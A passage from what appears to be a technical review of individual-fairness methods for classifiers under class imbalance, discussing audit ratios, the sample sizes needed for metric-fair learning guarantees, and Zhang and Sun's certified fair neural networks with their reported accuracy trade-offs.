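The ratio can also understate unfairness to a rare class. Suppose a classifier gives two similar applicants repayment probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Moving from 0.01 to 0.04 multiplies a defaulter's loss by 4.1, whereas moving from 0.04 to 0.01 multiplies a repayer's loss by only 1.4, because that loss was already high. Repayers in this example therefore have little influence on the audit value, both because they are few and because their ratios are smaller. Calculating the audit value separately for each class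 would correct for their small number but not for their smaller ratios.

In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) work out how much data a classifier needs for its fairness to extend to new people. They relax the Lipschitz condition so that a small share of random pairs may break it. A classifier that satisfies the relaxed condition on a large enough sample will very probably come close to satisfying it in the population.

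When a class is rare, the permitted share of failing pairs has to be very small. If 1% of applicants would repay, about 2% of random pairs include a repayer and 0.01% consist of two. A guarantee that lets 1% of pairs fail would allow a bank to break the condition for about half of the pairs that include a repayer, including every pair of two repayers. An auditor who checks 300 independent random pairs and finds no violation can be 95% confident that the overall violation rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 pairs with no violation. Checking 300 separate pairs of repayers would be more direct, but it requires 600 repayers, and so records of about 60,000 applicants.

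### Certified networks

A formal proof about a classifier requires no sampling. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) train neural networks to try to guarantee that changing a person's sensitive attribute never changes the output. The guarantee is meant to cover every possible input, not just the people in a test set, so it doesn't rely on an average that could obscure a rare class.

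Proving this about a finished network is hard. Zhang and Sun cite earlier work in which a verification program checked 25 trained classifiers. It found 19 unfair and was inconclusive for the other six. They therefore begin with an untrained network whose weights are close to zero, which is much easier to verify. The program certified all six of their starting networks, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. During training, they sometimes replace a person's recorded attribute with a random alternative. They choose the probability of replacement so that, on average, an update should not introduce any dependence on the attribute.

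When networks were trained with the new method, changing the sensitive attribute never altered a prediction on the test data. With ordinary training on law school data, changing the recorded gender altered 74% of predictions. The new method reduced this to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, but on COMPAS it lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 67.8%.

The claimed "guarantee" does not cover every network the procedure might produce, because the main theorem concerns the expected result of an update and part of the proof relies on a small-step approximation. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of a network that never receives the attribute and so passes any flip test.

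The main difficulty for research on class imbalance is that a network that gives everyone the same answer also counts as individually fair. Zhang and Sun use this fact to prove that a fair starting network exists. Their starting network for Adult had an accuracy of 75.4%, about what it would get by predicting that everyone is a low earner. After training, they examined the 98 people in the Adult test set whom their network misclassified and other methods got right. All 98 were among the roughly 1,560 high earners in the test set. Zhang and Sun suggest that the label distribution or the fairness constraint may have made the network more cautious about positive predictions. Training certified networks at several class ratios and reporting the share of positives each one recognises would help to distinguish between these explanations.
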